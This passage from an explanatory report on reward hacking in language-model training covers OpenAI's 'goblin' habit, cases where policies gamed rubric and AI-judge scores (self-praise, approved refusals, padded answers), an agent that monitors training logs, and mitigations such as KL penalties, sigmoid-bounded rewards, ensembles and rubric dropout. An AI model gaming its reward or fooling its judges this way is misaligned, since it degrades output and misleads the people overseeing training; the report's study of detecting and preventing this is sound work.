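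The researchers also built an AI agent that used the training logs to find when gaming began. It could read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change occurred and narrowed down when it started. It detected the gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs. A single response may look normal, and a phrase's growing frequency is visible only in comparison with earlier responses. These figures don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A real judge may also have many flaws at once.

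### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures became a stylistic habit that reached ordinary ChatGPT users. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a separate reward to encourage this style, and that reward also favoured the creature metaphors.

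After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI found the increase when it checked the model's verbal habits after users complained that it sounded overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" in a few responses had asked colleagues to include it in the check. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 launched in March 2026, some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo.

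The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response in the Nerdy style as elsewhere.

OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, but even a small advantage can make the words more common if it recurs across many prompts. OpenAI also did not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

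### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

An equal proportional rise can be small in absolute terms where the starting rate is low. If mentions doubled everywhere from the invented rates above, they would rise from 8 to 16 per hundred in the Nerdy style and from 1 to 2 per thousand elsewhere.

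OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. This made the words even more likely, including in settings where no reward had favoured them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

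Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small models. They fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one set of instructions and counted how often the word appeared under others. They did the same for three other habits, using 15 instructions. Habits learned under plain instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to spread widely, while those learned under more distinctive instructions tended to appear only under those instructions.

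The goblin habit stayed mostly confined to the playful set of instructions, with a rate 62 percentage points higher under those instructions than under others. This suggests that the effects of a reward confined to a distinctive style need not spread far by themselves, and that the reuse of outputs may have caused much of the spread in OpenAI's case. The comparison is loose, though, because these models learned by imitation and were far smaller than GPT-5.4.

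### Removing the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4. In training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. Removing only the reward would have left those words in the examples that later models learn from.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. As a temporary measure, OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction that suppressed the words without changing what the model had learned. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction was to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously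 relevant" to the request.

Whether the goblins count as gaming depends on whether the designer measures quality in single answers or across many. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. But a person who uses ChatGPT every day reads hundreds of answers, so the habit can become as tiresome as the repeated sunrise endings.

### Who noticed, and whether the reward gave a warning

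| Training | What earned the reward | What appeared | What revealed it | Warning from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (Baldo and colleagues) | A score learned from Reddit votes | "Galactic" in almost every story | An external AI judge and checks for repeated patterns | None: it kept rising |
| Reasoning judges (Liu and colleagues) | An AI judge's mark | Refusals with text approving them | Researchers who read the outputs | None: the large judge's marks rose too |
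| Medical and scientific rubrics (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Criteria that the judge marked as met | Undeserved credit and longer, less accurate answers | Stronger judges, with and without the rubric | None: it kept rising |
| Planted flaws (Wang and colleagues) | A rubric score plus a bonus | Self-praise, favoured words and formats | A separate score without the bonus | None: the total kept rising |
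| Nerdy style (OpenAI) | A score for playful style | Creature words | Users and employees | None that OpenAI reported |

Gaming and improvement both raise the reward, so a rising reward can't be used to tell them apart. A second score can be used for this only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw. The external judge's scores showed the decline in the galactic stories, but gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both rated the refusals favorably. In the goblin case, OpenAI says that no evaluation dropped and no training metric spiked.

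Different failures need different checks. A program that compared word frequencies at the start and end of training would have flagged "galactic" and probably "goblin". It would have missed a medical answer that gets credit for half a criterion, because the words differ every time. Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed the refusals immediately, but it works poorly for rare habits. At a hypothetical rate of one goblin per thousand ordinary responses, someone reading 100 of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

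## Limiting how far a reward is optimised

Most of the policies in the previous section improved before they got worse. If a score tracks quality only at first, a designer can try to limit how far training optimises the score instead of looking for a perfect one, but it is hard to know how far is safe.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation using a reward model in place of human readers, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

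They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n texts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the texts that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text has become. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

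$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The table shows this example as n grows.

| Texts to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
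| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred texts, and the decline is slow. The researchers chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is little help in choosing one for the other. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and a higher peak. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

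Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to texts unlike those the proxy learned from, such as much longer answers, because random errors in the proxy would not normally cause it. If the proxy equalled true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would partly select for noise, but quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score.

### What later work confirms and disputes

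*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-n, the true reward inevitably rises and then falls as optimisation increases.

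A flawed score does not by itself determine how quality changes as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every text by the same amount but still ranks texts correctly, so choosing by it never lowers quality. Under other conditions, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The average can also hide a fault. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot experiments in which the success rate rose during training while one particular failure became more common. Similarly, a story generator's plots could improve while one stock image spread through them.

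The 2022 work did not find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

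Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57%. They did not test human preferences or train a policy, so the rule is more useful as evidence of diminishing returns than for calculating a safe K for stories.

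### What a KL penalty makes optimal

The KL penalty turns distance from the starting policy into a cost. For one prompt, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where y ranges over all possible texts, r is the reward, π₀ is the reference model and λ is the weight of the penalty. Consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one text to another. If the expression in brackets were larger for the second text, the move would raise the total, so the policy could not yet be optimal. At the optimum, the brackets must therefore have the same value for every text the reference model can write. Solving for π gives

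$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reference model writes a gamed output 10% of the time, and the scorer gives that output 1 and all others 0. The next table shows how often the optimal policy writes the gamed output.

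| Penalty weight λ | Share of gamed outputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | Above 99.9% |

A penalty can therefore still permit almost complete gaming. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the quality lost to a flawed reward depends on exp(error/λ), where the error is the scorer's. For an error of 1, halving λ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises this exponential from about 7 to about 55.

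The penalty works best against outputs that the reference model almost never writes. If the gamed output had started at a probability of one in a million, the optimal policy would write it only about 2% of the time at λ = 0.1. At the same setting, a habit that starts at 10% ends up in almost all outputs. The penalty is therefore a reasonable defence against gibberish but a weak one against purple prose, which the model behind POLARIS-9B already wrote before training. The formula also does not include true quality, so the penalty holds back a rare, brilliant story as much as an equally rare exploit with the same score.

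### How well the penalty works

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate over two passes through the training data. The two results are compatible, since a policy that moves less in a fixed number of steps is less likely to pass the distance at which the gold score peaks.

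KL divergence from the reference model is also an imperfect measure of how much optimisation has damaged a policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can gain an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence if extreme scoring errors are common enough. Suppose a scorer gives one worthless text 10,000 points, and the reference model writes it once in a million attempts. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. The rest of the policy's output is almost unchanged, so the reward rises without the writing getting better.

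The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to make such extreme errors. The best exploit their search found was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 units of KL divergence, while raising the reward by roughly 0.02. They conclude that the danger is more likely with future reward models, and that a bounded reward prevents it.

Smaller errors can still do harm near the starting point. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The test had only 84 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof of safety.

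### Why some recipes leave it out

Designers can subtract the penalty from the reward or, as Lambert describes for GRPO, add it to the loss that training minimises. According to *ARMOR* (2026), reasoning systems often use the second form so that the penalty does not discourage long answers. The first form sums logarithms over every token, so a long story can receive a larger penalty than a short one even if each token's probability has changed by the same amount.

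Some recent recipes omit the penalty for moving away from the reference model, for reasons that have little to do with prose. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for maths and science problems, removed it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Financial Numerical Prediction and Allocation as Token Generation* (2026) repeats the argument from *DAPO* that the penalty works against the reward in short, structured tasks. It instead uses clipping and ends updates early once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated the samples.

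Leaving out the KL penalty can make training unstable even when the reward is correct. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error grew during training when there was no KL term and the only reward came at the end. But the paper's KL term measured distance from a recent version of the policy, so it limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved in total.

### Flattening the top of the reward

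Bounding the reward addresses the size of the prize. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference As Reward. It compares a text's score r with the score of a reference text for the same prompt and passes the difference through a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a reader would prefer the new text to the reference.

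Suppose the reference story scores 2, a good story scores 5 and a gamed story scores 10. Their new rewards are 0.50, 0.95 and 0.9997. Moving from the reference story to the good one originally added 3 points, and moving from the good story to the gamed one added 5. With the new rewards, those gains are 0.45 and 0.05. Under a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good story over the reference story by 92, but the odds of the gamed story over the good one by only 1.6. Training therefore still strongly favours a real improvement, but only slightly favours pushing the score further.

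The reference text matters because the curve is steepest where the two scores are equal. Without it, if a reward model scored ordinary stories around 8, they would all fall on the flat part of the curve and get nearly the same reward, leaving little signal for training. One reference text per prompt worked about as well as ten.

The researchers took a 2-billion-parameter model trained by imitation, trained it further with PPO, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the original model's. The table shows win rates adjusted for length, after one pass through the data and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test.

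| Reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| From a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Preference As Reward kept the policy near its peak, which gave the designer more time to stop training, but its best model was no better than ordinary PPO's best. After one pass, it led simple rescaling by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, although the abstract gives a margin of at least 5. After a second pass, the rescaled reward and the averaged reward model performed worse, while Preference As Reward maintained its performance.

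The fourth row shows that a reward that levels off at high scores can still let the policy get worse during training. The logarithm of a sigmoid also levels off at high scores, but it has no lower limit, and in this version the curve bends at a different score. Its policy had the highest win rate at its best checkpoint, but its win rate later fell below the starting model's.

Part of the benefit may be specific to PPO. Large rewards make it harder for PPO's second network to predict how well a text will score, and Fu and colleagues suggest this contributes to the collapse. When they switched to GRPO, which has no such network, they saw no reward hacking even with the unchanged reward, and the sigmoid gave only a slight advantage late in training. Reward hacking can still happen with GRPO, since Baldo and colleagues' galactic stories came from a GRPO run.

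GRPO can also undo the flattening. If four stories beat the reference by 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, the sigmoid compresses their rewards into a range of 0.002. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which spreads them out again to give advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. A designer who bounds the reward to discourage extreme scores should therefore use the difference from the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

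### Asking several reward models

A bounded reward still relies on one scorer's ranking. An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. If one model gives a self-praising story 3 points and four others give it −1, the mean is −0.2 and the median is −1, so the exploit no longer gets a positive reward.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models that differed only in their random starting points and in the order or selection of their data. Models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs often gave different scores to the texts that optimisation produced. Two models pretrained separately ranked different texts first among 16 candidates more than half the time.

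In best-of-n sampling of Reddit summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate AI judge detected more gaming after reinforcement learning.

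The ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared. When the researchers trained an assistant with reinforcement learning, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the quality of the policy trained on its average score approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of all such models. Adding models therefore cancels out their individual errors but not any bias they share. Five reward models trained on the votes behind *LitBench* would probably all give lower scores to first-person narration, however different their starting points.

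Ensembles also need their scores on a common scale. Because a Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between scores, two models can have different zero points for the same prompt, which makes a median or minimum across them meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by training each model so that its scores for the two responses in a pair sum to nearly zero. They found that the ensemble complemented the KL penalty, since the penalty limits how far the policy moves and the ensemble makes the score more reliable when the policy does move.

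### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* scores texts on a random subset of the rubric at each training step, usually dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria but keeping at least three. All texts in a GRPO group are scored on the same subset, since otherwise one text could beat another just by getting easier criteria.

The earlier lighthouse rubric shows the effect. Each row after the first hides one criterion.

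| Hidden criterion | Story A | Story B | B's lead in weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| The keeper's choice causes the wreck | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| The keeper changes | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.1 |
| The setting affects the plot | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| The story avoids stating its moral | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.3 |

Story A wins under two of the four reduced rubrics because B's lead depends on a few criteria. A story that was slightly better on every criterion would win under all four, so broad improvement is rewarded more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion.

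On average, however, training still favours B. Its average lead in the last four rows is 0.45, exactly three quarters of its lead under the full rubric, because each criterion counts three quarters of the time. The paper's appendix proves this scaling for the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. Dropout can slow the learning of a trick by adding noise, but the trick still raises the average reward. The paper presents this explanation as an intuition that its experiments have not established.

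The experiments used medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge not used in training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. Peak scores changed much less. On the scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points when none were hidden.

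Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a worse result than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Nearly all these results come from a single training run per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If two criteria reward the same thing, independently hiding half of all criteria hides both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and hiding each group together raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

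Nobody has yet reported a test on fiction. A story rubric may be harder to protect this way, because ornate prose can earn credit on several criteria at once, whichever ones remain.

### Stopping while readers still approve

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the quality of the text declines. The reward can keep rising after that point, so the designer needs to choose the checkpoint using a measure that training has not influenced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements along with other tests. For stories, that means asking readers to judge work from different checkpoints without telling them which checkpoint each story came from.

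Measuring readers' preference between two checkpoints to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 comparisons. If each comparison is between two 1,000-word stories, that is more than 50 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. A stronger AI judge can narrow down the checkpoints first, but readers should make the final choice, because the invented refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

At least some readers should also see ten stories from the same checkpoint, so they can notice repeated themes. If the designer compares many checkpoints, the winner's score will be partly due to luck, so a new group of readers should confirm the choice.

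After stopping, the designer can collect comparisons of the policy's current stories, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to final quality, so going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

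### Costs and effects on the optimum

Some of these methods only delay gaming, while others change which policy scores highest.

| Method | Main extra cost | Effect on the highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A second model in memory | Moves it towards the reference model |
| Sigmoid | A scored reference text for each prompt | None alone; with a KL penalty, makes extreme scores less worthwhile |
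| Ensemble | Several reward models to train and run | Moves it towards what the models agree on |
| Rubric dropout | No extra judge calls | None on average |
| Early stopping | Human readers | None, but training ends before reaching it |
| Retraining the reward model | New human comparisons | Changes it, perhaps by creating new flaws |

The sigmoid's entry is consistent with the earlier example in which it reversed the ranking of two policies, because those policies could not choose their best text every time. A policy free to write anything would always write the highest-scoring text, and the sigmoid does not change which text that is. Without a KL penalty or a stopping point, enough training could still reach that text.

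Penalties written during training, like those in Dynalize, change which text scores highest, but only for faults that a person or system has noticed. Adding human-written stories to each group pulls the policy towards good prose but doesn't correct the scorer. Potential-based shaping offers no protection because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

For a small project, a reward bounded by a sigmoid with a modest KL penalty is the natural starting point, since both are cheap and the sigmoid makes the penalty more effective. If the reward is a rubric, rubric dropout costs almost nothing to add. The money saved is better spent on human readers than on another reward model trained on the same votes, because readers can reject a habit that every scorer rates highly.
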